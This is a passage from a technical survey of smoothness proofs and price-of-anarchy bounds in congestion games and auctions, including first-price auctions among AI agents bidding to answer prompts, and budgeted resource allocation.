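If everybody takes the short option, nobody shares a resource and each player has cost 2. If everybody takes the long option, each g has one user and each h has two, so each player has cost 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switched to the short option would be the second user of one resource and the third user of the other, and would still have cost 5. Everybody taking the long option is therefore an equilibrium, in which every player is indifferent between the two options. The loads in this game are y = 1 with z = 1 or z = 2, where the inequality holds with equality.

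The bound of 4/3 for roads with delays ax + b does not contradict this, because it assumes each driver is too small to affect the delays.

For games with payoffs, the condition is that the deviation payoffs add up to at least λ·W(s*) − μ·W(s), where W is the welfare. The same steps guarantee at least a λ/(1 + μ) fraction of the optimal welfare. In valid utility games, for example, players might choose where to build facilities. Each extra facility adds less value than the one before, and each player earns at least what the group would lose without them. If extra facilities never reduce the total value, these games are (1, 1)-smooth, so their price of anarchy is at most 2. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) directly proves a bound for a game about ranking technologies, then shows that the game is also (1, 1)-smooth.

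### Smooth mechanisms

In an auction, the payments are part of what ties the players together, so Syrgkanis and Tardos put the revenue on the right-hand side in place of the welfare. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every combination of values v, each player has a possibly randomised action a*ᵢ such that, for every combination of actions a,

Σ uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·opt(v) − μ·R(a).

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and R(a) is the total payment under a. The action a*ᵢ may depend on v but not on a. In the first-price auction, bidding half of one's value gives λ = ½ and the random bid gives λ = 1 − 1/e, both with μ = 1.

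Kesselheim (2019), in *Smooth Mechanisms*, derives the price of anarchy in two cases. At an equilibrium, welfare is the sum of the payoffs plus the revenue, so

welfare ≥ λ·opt(v) + (1 − μ)·R(a).

If μ is at most 1, the last term is nonnegative, so welfare is at least λ·opt(v). If μ is more than 1, the last term is negative, and the proof needs an upper bound on revenue. Players who can stay out never pay more, on average, than the value of what they receive, so revenue is at most welfare. Substituting welfare for R(a) and rearranging gives welfare ≥ (λ/μ)·opt(v). In both cases, the price of anarchy is at most max(1, μ)/λ.

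The choice of deviation can change the bound a great deal. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins but everybody pays their bid. Suppose the bidder with the highest value v deviates to v/2 and the others deviate to zero, with each deviation tested against the rivals' current bids. Let p be the highest bid the first bidder faces. That bidder's payoff is v/2 after winning and −v/2 after losing, and losing requires p ≥ v/2. The payoff is therefore at least v/2 − 2p, which gives μ = 2 and a price of anarchy of at most 4. If the bidder instead draws a bid uniformly between 0 and v, the chance of winning against p ≤ v is (v − p)/v and the average payment is v/2, so the expected payoff is v/2 − p. This gives μ = 1 and a price of anarchy of at most 2.

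The proof needs a small change for second-price auctions, because the winner may pay far less than a rival would have to bid to take the item. The winning bids replace the revenue on the right-hand side of the inequality, and the bound holds only if nobody bids above their value. This assumption rules out the "bullying" equilibria that Babaioff and colleagues describe.

### From pure equilibria to learning

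Most of the method's generality comes from the rule that a*ᵢ may not depend on the others' actions. Suppose two items are sold in two first-price auctions, and each of two bidders wants just one item, which is worth 1 to them. If both bidders choose fixed bids, a natural deviation for each is to bid just above the current price of the item they would get in the optimum. Adding up the payoffs from this deviation shows that every pure Nash equilibrium is optimal.

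The argument fails if the bidders randomise, because a bidder does not know the current price when choosing a bid. Roughgarden and colleagues describe such an equilibrium, with each bidder allowed to bid on only one item. Each bidder picks an item by tossing a coin, then bids at most x with probability x/(1 − x), for x up to ½. A bid of x wins if the rival chose the other item or bid less, so its expected payoff is

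(1 − x)·(½ + ½·x/(1 − x)) = ½

for every x in the range, and a higher bid earns less. Half the time both bidders choose the same item and the other goes unsold. Expected welfare is 1.5 instead of 2, a ratio of 4/3.

A smoothness proof avoids this problem. Its inequality holds for every combination of actions, always with the same deviation a*ᵢ, so it still holds after averaging over any distribution of actions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by switching to a fixed action such as a*ᵢ. The same bound therefore holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem.

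The bound also covers players who are still learning, because play without regret amounts to a coarse correlated equilibrium. It limits the average loss over many rounds, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as play continues, even if the players' strategies never converge.

If players tolerate costs up to 1 + ε times that of their best alternative, the same inequality bounds the ratio by (1 + ε)λ/(1 − (1 + ε)μ), as long as (1 + ε)μ is below 1. For affine congestion games and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.9 instead of 2.5. Roughgarden also uses the inequality to show that the cost of any equilibrium in an affine congestion game is at most the optimal cost with two copies of every player.

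### Private values

Private values cause a different difficulty. In the two-item auctions, suppose each bidder deviates by bidding half their value for the item they would get in the optimal allocation. Which item that is depends on everybody's values, and a bidder knows only their own. The bidder cannot carry out the deviation, so the equilibrium condition does not imply that it would be unprofitable.

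Bidder i does not know the others' values but does know their distributions, so bidder i can draw a value for each of the others and play the deviation that would be right if the drawn values were the real ones. This deviation uses only information that the bidder has, so it cannot be profitable at a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

So far, bidder i is responding to imaginary values while the others bid according to their real ones, and the smoothness inequality does not apply directly. But if all values are independent, the real and the imaginary values of the others have the same distribution, and neither depends on vᵢ. Swapping them leaves bidder i's expected payoff unchanged. After the swap, bidder i makes the right deviation for the real values, and the others bid as if they had different ones. Their bids may be foolish, but smoothness holds for every combination of bids. Summing over the bidders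 and averaging gives

E[sum of equilibrium payoffs] ≥ λ·E[opt] − μ·E[R],

and the ratio max(1, μ)/λ follows as before. An analyst who has checked the inequality for known values and fixed actions therefore gets the bound for every Bayes–Nash equilibrium with independent values.

The swap is slightly harder in games where the right-hand side contains the social cost, because the cost of an outcome can depend on the players' private information. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) therefore requires the inequality to hold even when s and s* belong to players with different private information. The proof for affine congestion games meets this requirement because it uses only the number of players on each resource. So the ratio of 5/2 also applies when drivers' origins and destinations are private, as long as they are independent across drivers.

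### Why correlation breaks the argument

If values are correlated, a bidder's own value carries information about the others' values and so about their bids. The others' real bids then no longer match bids drawn independently of vᵢ, so the swap fails. The bound itself can also fail, as Roughgarden shows with a family of routing games.

In one such game there are 100 drivers and 110 roads, and each driver's delay on a road equals the number of drivers using it. Ten roads, chosen at random, are common to all drivers, and each driver is randomly assigned a different one of the other 100 as a private road. Each driver sees a list of the 11 roads they may use, the 10 common ones and their private one, but isn't told which is which.

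A planner would send every driver down their private road, for a total cost of 100. The drivers cannot tell the roads apart, and it is an equilibrium for each to choose from their list at random. On a common road, a driver meets each of the 99 others with probability 1/11, so the expected cost is 1 + 9 = 10. The private road has a cost of 1. The average cost per driver is therefore (10 × 10 + 1)/11 ≈ 9.2, compared with 1 under the planner, so the ratio is about 9.2. With 10,000 drivers and 10,100 roads, the same construction gives a ratio of about 99. The ratio grows like the square root of the number of drivers, even though the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth for every possible set of lists. A driver who tries to find the private road by imagining the others' lists will usually mistake a common road for it.

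*The power of mediators* (2025) finds the same pattern in valid utility games with private information. When players' information is independent, a broad class of equilibria achieves at least about 32% of the optimal welfare, so the ratio is at most about 3.2. When it is correlated, the guaranteed share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of players n grows, and some games have equilibria with welfare that low.

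The proof for the first-price auction still works when bidders' values are correlated, because a bidder can calculate both deviations, the half-value bid and the random bid, from her own value alone. The equilibrium condition applies to these deviations directly, whatever her value reveals about the others, so the welfare guarantee of 1 − 1/e holds for every joint distribution of values. Roughgarden and colleagues call this property smoothness with private deviations.

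In a first-price auction, every bidder can try the deviation because a losing bid costs nothing. In an all-pay auction, only the bidder with the highest value should bid, so the deviation depends on knowing who that is. Other bidders who try it and lose must still pay, and their losses make the sum of utilities too low for the proof to work. The 2017 survey by Roughgarden and colleagues lists the price of anarchy of all-pay auctions with correlated values as an open problem.

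### Many auctions at once

Sellers often run separate auctions for items that the same people want, and a bidder's value for one item may depend on whether they win another. The equilibria of such a market are much harder to describe than those of a single auction, but if each auction is smooth, the market as a whole is smooth too.

The proof is easiest when each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of the items in it. Each auction then has its own smoothness inequality, and adding these up gives the inequality for the market, with the same λ and μ.

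Now suppose that items can partly replace one another, for instance with these values:

| Bundle | Value | List 1 (A = 3, B = 1) | List 2 (A = 2, B = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each bundle's value is the larger of its totals under two price lists. Roughgarden and colleagues call a valuation complement-free if each bundle's value is its largest total under some set of such lists. Every submodular valuation, in which an item adds less value the more one already has, is complement-free. The lists come from the orders in which the items could arrive, and each list records the value each item adds on arrival in that order.

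The composition theorem of Syrgkanis and Tardos covers all complement-free values. For each bidder, pick a list that gives the exact value of the bundle the bidder would get in the optimum, and pretend that this list is the bidder's valuation. Under the lists, values simply add up, so the easy case applies and supplies a deviation for every bidder. Replacing the lists with the true values can only help, for two reasons:

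- No list ever exceeds the true value of a bundle, so the deviations earn at least as much under the true values as under the lists.
- The lists give the optimal bundles their full value, so the optimum under the lists is at least the true optimum.

The market as a whole is therefore (λ, μ)-smooth if each auction is.

A single first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth. The composition theorem gives the same result for any number of simultaneous auctions, and the extension theorem extends the resulting welfare bound to private values. So if bidders have independent submodular values, every Bayes–Nash equilibrium reaches at least 63% of the optimal welfare, and the proof doesn't require describing any of these equilibria.

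No better guarantee is possible for this family, as the example with two bidders and two items shows when extended to n of each. If every bidder picks an item at random, an item has no bidder with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This approaches 1/e as n grows, so the share of items sold approaches 1 − 1/e.

The theorem requires complement-free values. When items are complements, like a left shoe and a right shoe, simultaneous first-price auctions can have equilibria that achieve an arbitrarily small share of the optimal welfare.

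The result is weaker if the auctions run one after another, because a deviation in one auction can change what happens in all the later ones. Syrgkanis and Tardos therefore let a player behave as at equilibrium until the right auction comes up, and deviate only then. For bidders who want just one item, a sequence of (λ, μ)-smooth mechanisms is (λ, μ + 1)-smooth. With first-price auctions, the guarantee drops from about 63% of the optimal welfare to half that, a ratio of about 3.2.

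Smoothness can also pass from an easier problem to a harder one. Computing the best allocation exactly is often impractical, so an algorithm may first solve a relaxed version of the problem, such as one that allows fractions of items, and then round the solution. *Algorithms as Mechanisms* (Dütting, Kesselheim and Tardos, 2015) studies such algorithms when bidders pay what they bid. If a smoothness proof shows that the relaxed mechanism has a price of anarchy of at most β, and the rounding does not depend on the bids and preserves at least 1/α of each bidder's value on average, then the resulting mechanism has a price of anarchy of at most 2αβ. In auctions of many identical units, this bound is a constant, whereas the more accurate method of choosing the exact best allocation for the submitted bids gives a ratio that grows with the number of bidders and units.

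Recent work on online advertising uses the same two steps. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) proves smoothness for a single first-price auction with different types of bidder, then extends the bound to simultaneous auctions with its own theorem. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) still gives e/(e − 1) as the benchmark for simultaneous first-price auctions, and studies a variant in which a bidder scales all bids by one multiplier instead of choosing each separately.

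### Where the method overstates the loss

A smoothness bound automatically applies to coarse correlated equilibria, so it cannot be smaller than the loss at the worst of them. It may therefore overstate the worst-case loss over a narrower class of equilibria.

A smoothness proof cannot always give the exact price of anarchy for pure equilibria, because its bound also covers mixed equilibria. Suppose each player chooses one of several parallel links with affine delays, every link is open to every player, and the social cost is the total delay. The price of anarchy for pure equilibria is then 4/3. Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six links, where each link's delay equals its number of users. At a pure equilibrium the players use different links and each has a delay of 1. It is also an equilibrium for every player to choose a link uniformly at random, which gives each an expected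 delay of 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. The ratio is 3/2, so no smoothness proof can give 4/3.

Roughgarden proves that, for congestion games with any set of permitted delay functions that never fall as traffic rises, the best smoothness bound equals the true worst case over pure equilibria. The 5/2 bound for affine delays is one instance. The theorem does not cover games restricted to parallel links, because this subfamily excludes the worst games in the larger family.

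A smoothness bound can be much larger than the exact ratio for known values. For the Kelly mechanism, which divides a resource in proportion to the bids, Syrgkanis and Tardos prove (2 − √3, 1)-smoothness, which gives a ratio of about 3.73. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the exact ratio for known values is 4/3. Unlike 4/3, the larger bound also covers private values and learning.

Sometimes the method gives no useful bound. In some models of network formation, players pay for links and want to be close to everybody else, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If only one player switches to their part of the optimal network, the network may become disconnected. The left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is then infinite, so no λ and μ satisfy it. Researchers have still bounded the price of anarchy for pure equilibria of these games by choosing deviations that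 depend on the equilibrium.

A similar change of method helps in auctions. Values are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. For simultaneous first-price auctions with such values, the known smoothness bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of items. Feldman, Fu, Gravin and Lucier chose deviations that depend on the equilibrium and proved an upper bound of 2 for any number of items.

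The smoothness condition, like the ratio itself, requires the players' payoffs to have a common unit. For games without one, *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) measures welfare by a weighted product of the payoffs instead of their sum, and replaces the smoothness inequality with one in product form. Its bounds don't depend on the units and still extend to coarse correlated equilibria.

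The worst-case loss of the first-price auction depends heavily on which games are included. The proof with private deviations covers correlated values, and 1 − 1/e is exact for those. For independent values, *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) shows that the price of anarchy is about 1.16 instead of 1.58.

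## How the value depends on which games are counted

The first-price auction's price of anarchy is 1.16 over games with independent values and 1.58 over games with correlated values. Narrowing or widening the family of games further, or counting more kinds of equilibrium, can also change the ratio.

| Values of the bidders | Equilibria counted | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Known to everybody | Nash, correlated | 1 |
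| Private, independent, all from one distribution | Bayes–Nash | 1 |
| Private, independent, from different distributions | Bayes–Nash | e²/(e² − 1) ≈ 1.16 |
| Private, with any joint distribution | Bayes–Nash | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 |
| Known to everybody, nobody bids above their value | Coarse correlated | about 1.23 |
| Known to everybody, any bids | Coarse correlated | e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 |

A known value is a distribution with only one possible value. Games with known values are therefore a special case of games with independent values, which are a special case of games with correlated values. The ratio cannot fall as the family widens. The last two rows are for known values again but include more equilibria.

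### Bidders who differ

If all values come independently from one distribution, the auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which everybody uses the same increasing bidding function. The bidder with the highest value therefore always bids the most, so no welfare is lost. In an example from Roughgarden and colleagues, n bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each bids (n − 1)/n of their value.

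When the distributions differ, bidders shade their bids by different amounts, and the highest bid can come from someone who doesn't value the item most. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* gives a small example. A strong bidder is known to value the item at 1, and a rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The strong bidder should always win because they value the item more. But if they always bid the same amount, the rival would bid just above it whenever the item was worth more than that to the rival, so the strong bidder has to randomize their bid.

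In one equilibrium, a rival with value v bids 1 − 1/(4v), or 0 if v is below ¼. The rival's bid is then at most b with probability 1/(4(1 − b)). The strong bidder earns 1 − b with that probability by bidding b, so its expected profit is ¼ for every b between 0 and ¾. It can therefore randomise between ½ and ¾, with probabilities that make the rival's bids optimal too. A rival with a value of ¾ bids ⅔ and wins about 55% of the time. Over all values, the rival wins a quarter of the auctions, and its average value when it wins is about 0.85. Expected welfare is about 0.963 instead of 1, a ratio of 1.04.

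The example is sensitive to the strong bidder's value. If that value were 2 instead of 1, always bidding 1 would be an equilibrium strategy for the strong bidder, who would always win.

In the worst case for independent values, one bidder values the item at 1 and faces a very large number of weak rivals instead of a single one. Each rival has a tiny chance of valuing the item at all, and with probability 4/e², or about 54%, none of them does. A weak rival has to outbid the other weak rivals as well as the strong bidder, so it bids closer to its value than a lone rival would. The strong bidder has an expected payoff of 4/e² from any bid between 0 and about 0.46, and bids 0 a quarter of the time.

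| Highest value among the rivals | That rival's bid | Chance that the bid beats the strong bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0.61 | 0.32 | 77% |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | 100% |

To calculate the total loss, let the highest rival value be 1 − t·e^(2−2t), where t runs from 1 to 2. A rival with this value beats the strong bidder with probability t²/4, and welfare then falls short of 1 by t·e^(2−2t). The highest rival value is at most this large with probability 4e^(2t−4)/t², so its density in t is 8e^(2t−4)(t − 1)/t³. The product of the shortfall, the rival's chance of winning and the density is 2(t − 1)/e². Integrating this from 1 to 2 gives a total loss of 1/e², so welfare is 1 − 1/e², about 86.5% of the optimum.

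In 2022, Jin and Lu proved in *Settling the Efficiency of the First-Price Auction* that no game with independent values has a worse ratio than the worst known example, about 1.15. They explain that a smoothness proof never uses independence, so its bound must also hold for correlated values and cannot go below 1.58. Hoy, Taggart and Wang had earlier reached a bound of about 1.35 by partly using independence.

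Jin and Lu work backwards from bids to values. A bidder raises a bid until the gain from winning slightly more often equals the cost of paying slightly more. If Bₖ(b) is the probability that rival k bids at most b, a bidder who chooses b must therefore have the value

v = b + 1 / Σ (Bₖ′(b)/Bₖ(b)),

where the sum runs over the rivals. With one rival whose bids are uniform between 0 and ½, for example, B′/B is 1/b and v is 2b, which is the familiar rule of bidding half one's value. The equations from values to bids usually have no closed-form solution, but this direction is a formula. Jin and Lu could therefore search over distributions of bids instead of over games and their equilibria, and they narrowed that search step by step to the strong bidder and the crowd.

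The worst-case ratio for first-price auctions is 1.16 even if bidders always play the best equilibrium. The worst game also has a fully efficient equilibrium, but *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (Jin and Lu, 2022) alters the game slightly so that only the inefficient equilibrium remains, with almost the same welfare. With correlated values, the worst-case ratio is 1.58, again even at the best equilibrium.

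### Values that move together

When values are correlated, two weak bidders can drive each other's bids up to their shared value while the strong bidder bids almost nothing. An example by Vasilis Syrgkanis reaches the ratio e/(e − 1) exactly. A strong bidder values the item at 1. Two weak bidders share a value w, which is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

Each weak bidder knows that the other has the same value, so both bid w, and neither can gain by changing. A strong bidder who bids x wins with probability 1/(e(1 − x)) and earns 1/e on average for any x in the range, so bidding 0 is as good as any other bid. If the strong bidder bids 0, a weak bidder wins unless w is 0, which happens with probability 1/e. The average of w is 1 − 2/e, so expected welfare is 1/e + (1 − 2/e) = 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the optimum.

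This cannot happen when values are independent, because a weak bidder could not be sure that a rival valued the item as much, and would bid below their own value. The smoothness proof for a single item covers every joint distribution of values, so 1.58 is also an upper bound on the price of anarchy.

### Several items

That limit fails when the sale includes several items. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) gives an example with correlated values in which the price of anarchy of simultaneous first-price auctions grows at least in proportion to n^(1/6) with n bidders, even though each bidder wants only one item. This lower bound grows slowly, since n^(1/6) is only 10 for a million bidders, but it means that no single number bounds the ratio for the whole family of games.

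Restricting bids can also create a loss where there was none. If values are known and add up across items, and bidders can choose each bid freely, every pure Nash equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions is optimal. Online advertisers, however, often set their bids by scaling all their values by one multiplier, because they take part in too many auctions to choose each bid separately.

Suppose bidder 1 values item A at 3 and item B at 1, while bidders 2 and 3 want only B and value it at 0.5. Bidders 2 and 3 drive each other's bids up to 0.5. Bidder 1 can win A with a bid of almost nothing, for a payoff of nearly 3. To win B as well, bidder 1 needs a multiplier of at least ½, which would also raise the price of A to at least 1.5 and leave a payoff of at most 2. So B goes to a bidder who values it at 0.5, and welfare is 3.5 instead of 4.

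*Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* shows that the price of anarchy for this kind of bidding is exactly e/(e − 1), as is the ratio at the best equilibrium. This value covers only games that have a pure equilibrium, and some games with just two bidders and two items have none.

### The same games with more equilibria

For one item with known values, the loss appears only when the analyst counts coarse correlated equilibria. Feldman and colleagues found that the worst-case welfare is then 63% of the optimum. This is the same share as in Syrgkanis's example with correlated values, and the same distribution of bids produces the loss in both cases.

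Suppose a strong bidder values the item at 1 and a weak bidder values it at 0. Both bid the same random amount, which is at most x with probability 1/(e(1 − x)). If both bids are 0, the weak bidder wins by a negligible margin, and otherwise the strong bidder does. The strong bidder wins with probability 1 − 1/e and pays 1 − 2/e on average, for a payoff of 1/e. Any fixed bid in the range of the random amount would also earn the strong bidder 1/e. The weak bidder earns 0 and could not do better. Expected welfare is 1 − 1/e.

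This arrangement requires the other bidder to offer as much as 0.63 for an item worth nothing to them, but only in auctions that the strong bidder wins. If nobody bids above their value, a strong bidder facing a rival with value w can secure 1 − w by bidding just over w, so the strong bidder gets at least that much in any equilibrium. Feldman and colleagues prove that welfare is then at least about 81.4% of the optimum, a ratio of 1.23, and that some equilibrium reaches this bound. In that equilibrium, the rival's value is about 0.73 and the rival wins about 68% of the time.

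For some combinations, only bounds are known. Jin and Lu's 2022 table of known results gives bounds of 1.16 and 1.58 on the price of anarchy for correlated equilibria with independent private values.

### Auctions among AI agents

A market operator usually knows something about the bidders and can use that knowledge to define a smaller family of games with a better bound. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research applied this idea to markets in which AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the prompt, and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its cost of answering.

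Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, write the price of anarchy as the worst share of the optimal welfare:

inf over μ, inf over s ∈ BNE(μ), of E[W(s(V), V)] / E[OPT(V)].

Here μ is the prior, the joint distribution of the agents' values V. BNE(μ) is the set of Bayes–Nash equilibria under that prior in which nobody bids above their value, W is the winner's value, and OPT is the highest value. The infimum over every prior μ is 1 − 1/e. The paper's own results instead bound the share for each prior that meets a condition.

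The condition is a competitive floor. In its simplest form, at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α of the expected top value or more. Every equilibrium then reaches at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the optimal welfare. If a rival always values the prompt at half the expected top value, the guarantee rises from about 63% to about 82%, and the ratio falls from 1.58 to 1.23.

A small change to the smoothness argument for the 1 − 1/e bound shows this. Let f be the floor, α times the expected top value. Two agents are always willing to pay f, so competition between them keeps the winning bid p at f or higher. An agent with value v can deviate by bidding f plus the usual random bid for value v − f. With this deviation, the agent with the highest value earns at least (1 − 1/e)(v − f) − (p − f). Adding the seller's revenue p gives at least (1 − 1/e)v + f/e, and averaging over v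 gives the formula.

A floor that holds on every prompt is unrealistic, since some prompts will suit only one model. Trivedi and colleagues therefore allow it to fail with probability ε and count how many agents, m, clear it the rest of the time. Suppose m agents reach 90% of the expected top value on 90% of prompts:

| Agents that clear the floor | Guaranteed share of optimal welfare | Price of anarchy at most |
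|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.35 |
| 16 | 84% | 1.19 |

With only two such agents, the floor gives no improvement, because an agent who suspects that its one serious rival is missing can bid far below its value. A platform can also supply the floor itself by entering its own model and bidding that model's announced value. The formula then holds with α equal to the model's average value divided by the expected top value, so the model does not have to be good on every prompt.

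Trivedi and colleagues also show that the 1 − 1/e² guarantee nearly holds if values are nearly independent. For a fixed number of agents, the shortfall from that guarantee shrinks to zero as the dependence between values does. Models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, which makes their values correlated, but much of that correlation may disappear once everybody can see the prompt.

The researchers tested the theory on EmbedLLM, a dataset with the scored answers of 112 language models to more than 30,000 prompts. They dropped two models of unknown size. For each of the other 110, they estimated the chance of a correct answer from the 16 most similar prompts and subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 clusters and assumed that each bidder knew the cluster, its own value and the distribution of its rivals' values. They then computed approximate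 equilibria by letting simulated bidders repeatedly respond to one another. They computed both a typical equilibrium and an adversarial one, in which each bidder picks the response that harms welfare most while keeping at least 95% of its best possible payoff.

| How the market assigns prompts | Share of optimal welfare | Share in the method's worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
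| Auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The comparison with a fixed choice for each cluster favours the auction, because bidders know their value for the individual prompt, while the fixed choice depends only on the cluster. The competitive-floor theorem guarantees 79.9% for this market, well above 63% and well below what the simulation found. The adversarial search may have missed the worst equilibrium, so the true worst case for this market could be lower than 98.8%.

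Smaller markets lost more welfare. Trivedi and colleagues put together four groups of four models with nearly the same optimal welfare but different amounts of competition.

| Group | Average gap between best and runner-up | Winner's shading | Largest loss the theorem allows | Loss in the adversarial equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
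| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| One general model, three weak niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |
| Two general models, two weak niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |

One more credible rival cut the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%, even though half of the group was still weak. Thousands of random groups followed the same pattern. Among groups for which the theorem guaranteed barely more than 63% of the optimal welfare, all but the worst 0.1% kept at least 82% of it in the adversarial equilibrium. Among groups with a guarantee of 90% or more, all but the worst 0.1% kept at least 96%.

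### Dividing one resource

Counting a wider family of games can raise a mechanism's price of anarchy and change which of two mechanisms is better. The Kelly mechanism, in which users pay their bids and share the resource in proportion to them, has a price of anarchy of 4/3 when users have no budget limits.

The loss comes entirely from users who understand that their own bid moves the price. The lecture notes *The Quality of Solutions* (Ré, 2005) contrast them with users who treat the price per unit as fixed. Users of this second kind each buy until another unit is worth no more to them than the price. They all face the same price, so the division is optimal.

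Sanghavi and Hajek kept the rule that users pay their bids and looked for a better way to divide the resource. For two users, their method gives the lower bidder a share equal to half the ratio of the lower bid to the higher one, and gives the higher bidder the rest. With bids of 1 and 3, the lower bidder gets 1/6 of the resource, compared with 1/4 under Kelly's mechanism.

Suppose one user values the resource at 1 per unit and the other at a, where a is less than 1. At equilibrium, the user with the lower value gets a share of a/(1 + a) under the Kelly mechanism and a/2 under the Sanghavi–Hajek rule, and each unit of that share lowers welfare by 1 − a. The worst case for the Kelly mechanism is a ≈ 0.41, where the ratio is about 1.21. The worst case for the Sanghavi–Hajek rule is a = ½, where welfare is 7/8 and the ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14. Sanghavi and Hajek proved that no rule in which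 users pay their bids can have a ratio below 8/7. For more than two users, they had experimental evidence that their rule's ratio is only slightly above 8/7, whereas the Kelly ratio rises towards 4/3 as the number of users grows.

### Budgets reverse the order

Total value is not a useful benchmark when users have budgets, because the loss can be unbounded. Suppose user A values the resource at 1,000 per unit but can spend only 0.01, and user B values it at 1 per unit and has ample money. Under the Kelly mechanism, B's best reply to a bid of 0.01 is 0.09, so A gets a tenth of the resource. Welfare is about 101, while giving A everything would yield 1,000. The ratio is about 10, and it grows without limit as A's budget shrinks and A's value rises. No mechanism that uses only bids can distinguish A from a user who places little value on the resource.

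Caragiannis and Voudouris therefore measure liquid welfare, which caps each user's value at that user's budget. If user i gets the share dᵢ, values it at vᵢ(dᵢ) and has the budget cᵢ, the liquid welfare is

Σ min{vᵢ(dᵢ), cᵢ}.

In the example, A counts for 0.01 and B for 0.9, for a total of 0.91. The best possible total is about 1.01, because A reaches the cap with a very small share of the resource. The ratio is 1.11. Without budgets, liquid welfare equals ordinary welfare.

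By this measure, the Kelly mechanism has a price of anarchy of 2 and the Sanghavi–Hajek rule has one of 3. The order has reversed:

| Family of games | Kelly | Sanghavi–Hajek |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, no budgets | about 1.21 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| Any number of users, with budgets | 2 | 3 |

Most of the proof is about finding the worst games. Caragiannis and Voudouris take any game with an equilibrium and pick one user. They give this user an unlimited budget and a constant value λ per unit, set so that the user's bid s satisfies the equilibrium condition. Every other user gets a budget equal to their current payment, and a value that reaches this budget even if they receive none of the resource. (A value that rises to the budget over a very small amount of the resource comes arbitrarily close to this.) If they pick the right user, the change lowers the optimum by no more than it lowers the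 liquid welfare at equilibrium, so the ratio cannot fall.

The rest takes a few lines. Let C be the sum of the other users' bids. They count for C in total whatever they receive, so the planner gives the whole resource to the user picked out, for a liquid welfare of C + λ. At equilibrium that user has the share s/(s + C), and liquid welfare is C + λs/(s + C). Raising the bid by a small amount adds C/(s + C)² times that amount to the share. At the best bid, this extra share is worth exactly what it costs, so λ = (s + C)²/C. Substituting this gives

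ratio = (2C² + 2sC + s²) / (C² + sC + s²) = 2 − s²/(C² + sC + s²).

The ratio never exceeds 2 and approaches 2 as s shrinks. With C = 1 and s = 1, λ is 4 and the ratio is 5/3. With s = 0.1, λ is 1.21. The equilibrium is then worth 1.11 and the optimum 2.21, so the ratio is 1.99. Under the Kelly mechanism's rules, these bids are an equilibrium of the altered game, so the bound is exact.

The same calculation for two users shows why the Sanghavi–Hajek rule does worse. If the other user bids C, a small bid of s buys a share of s/(2C), about half of what it would buy under Kelly. A user who values the resource at 2C per unit therefore gains nothing from bidding more. The optimum is C + 2C and the equilibrium is worth only C + s, so the ratio approaches 3 as s approaches 0. Favouring the higher bidder helps without budgets because a high bid comes from a high value, but a user with a budget may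 bid C when their liquid value is no more than C.

No rule for n users can have a ratio below 2 − 1/n, so a different rule could improve little on 2. The figure of 2 holds only for pure Nash equilibria. For coarse correlated and Bayes–Nash equilibria, Caragiannis and Voudouris cite an upper bound of 2.618 from earlier work.

### Auctions with budgets

*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, September 2026) has since bounded the price of anarchy of many common auction formats over the wider set of coarse correlated equilibria. In its model, budgets limit a bidder's average spending, and the cap applies to the bidder's average value. In the first row of the table, a bidder has XOS values if each bundle is worth its largest total under a set of price lists, as in the composition theorem.

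| Format | Without budgets | With budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous first-price auctions, XOS values | 1.58 | 2.19 |
| Simultaneous second-price auctions | 2 | 2 |
| Identical units, all sold at the highest losing bid | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Ranked advertising slots, each sold at the next bid down | 2.31 | 2.58 |

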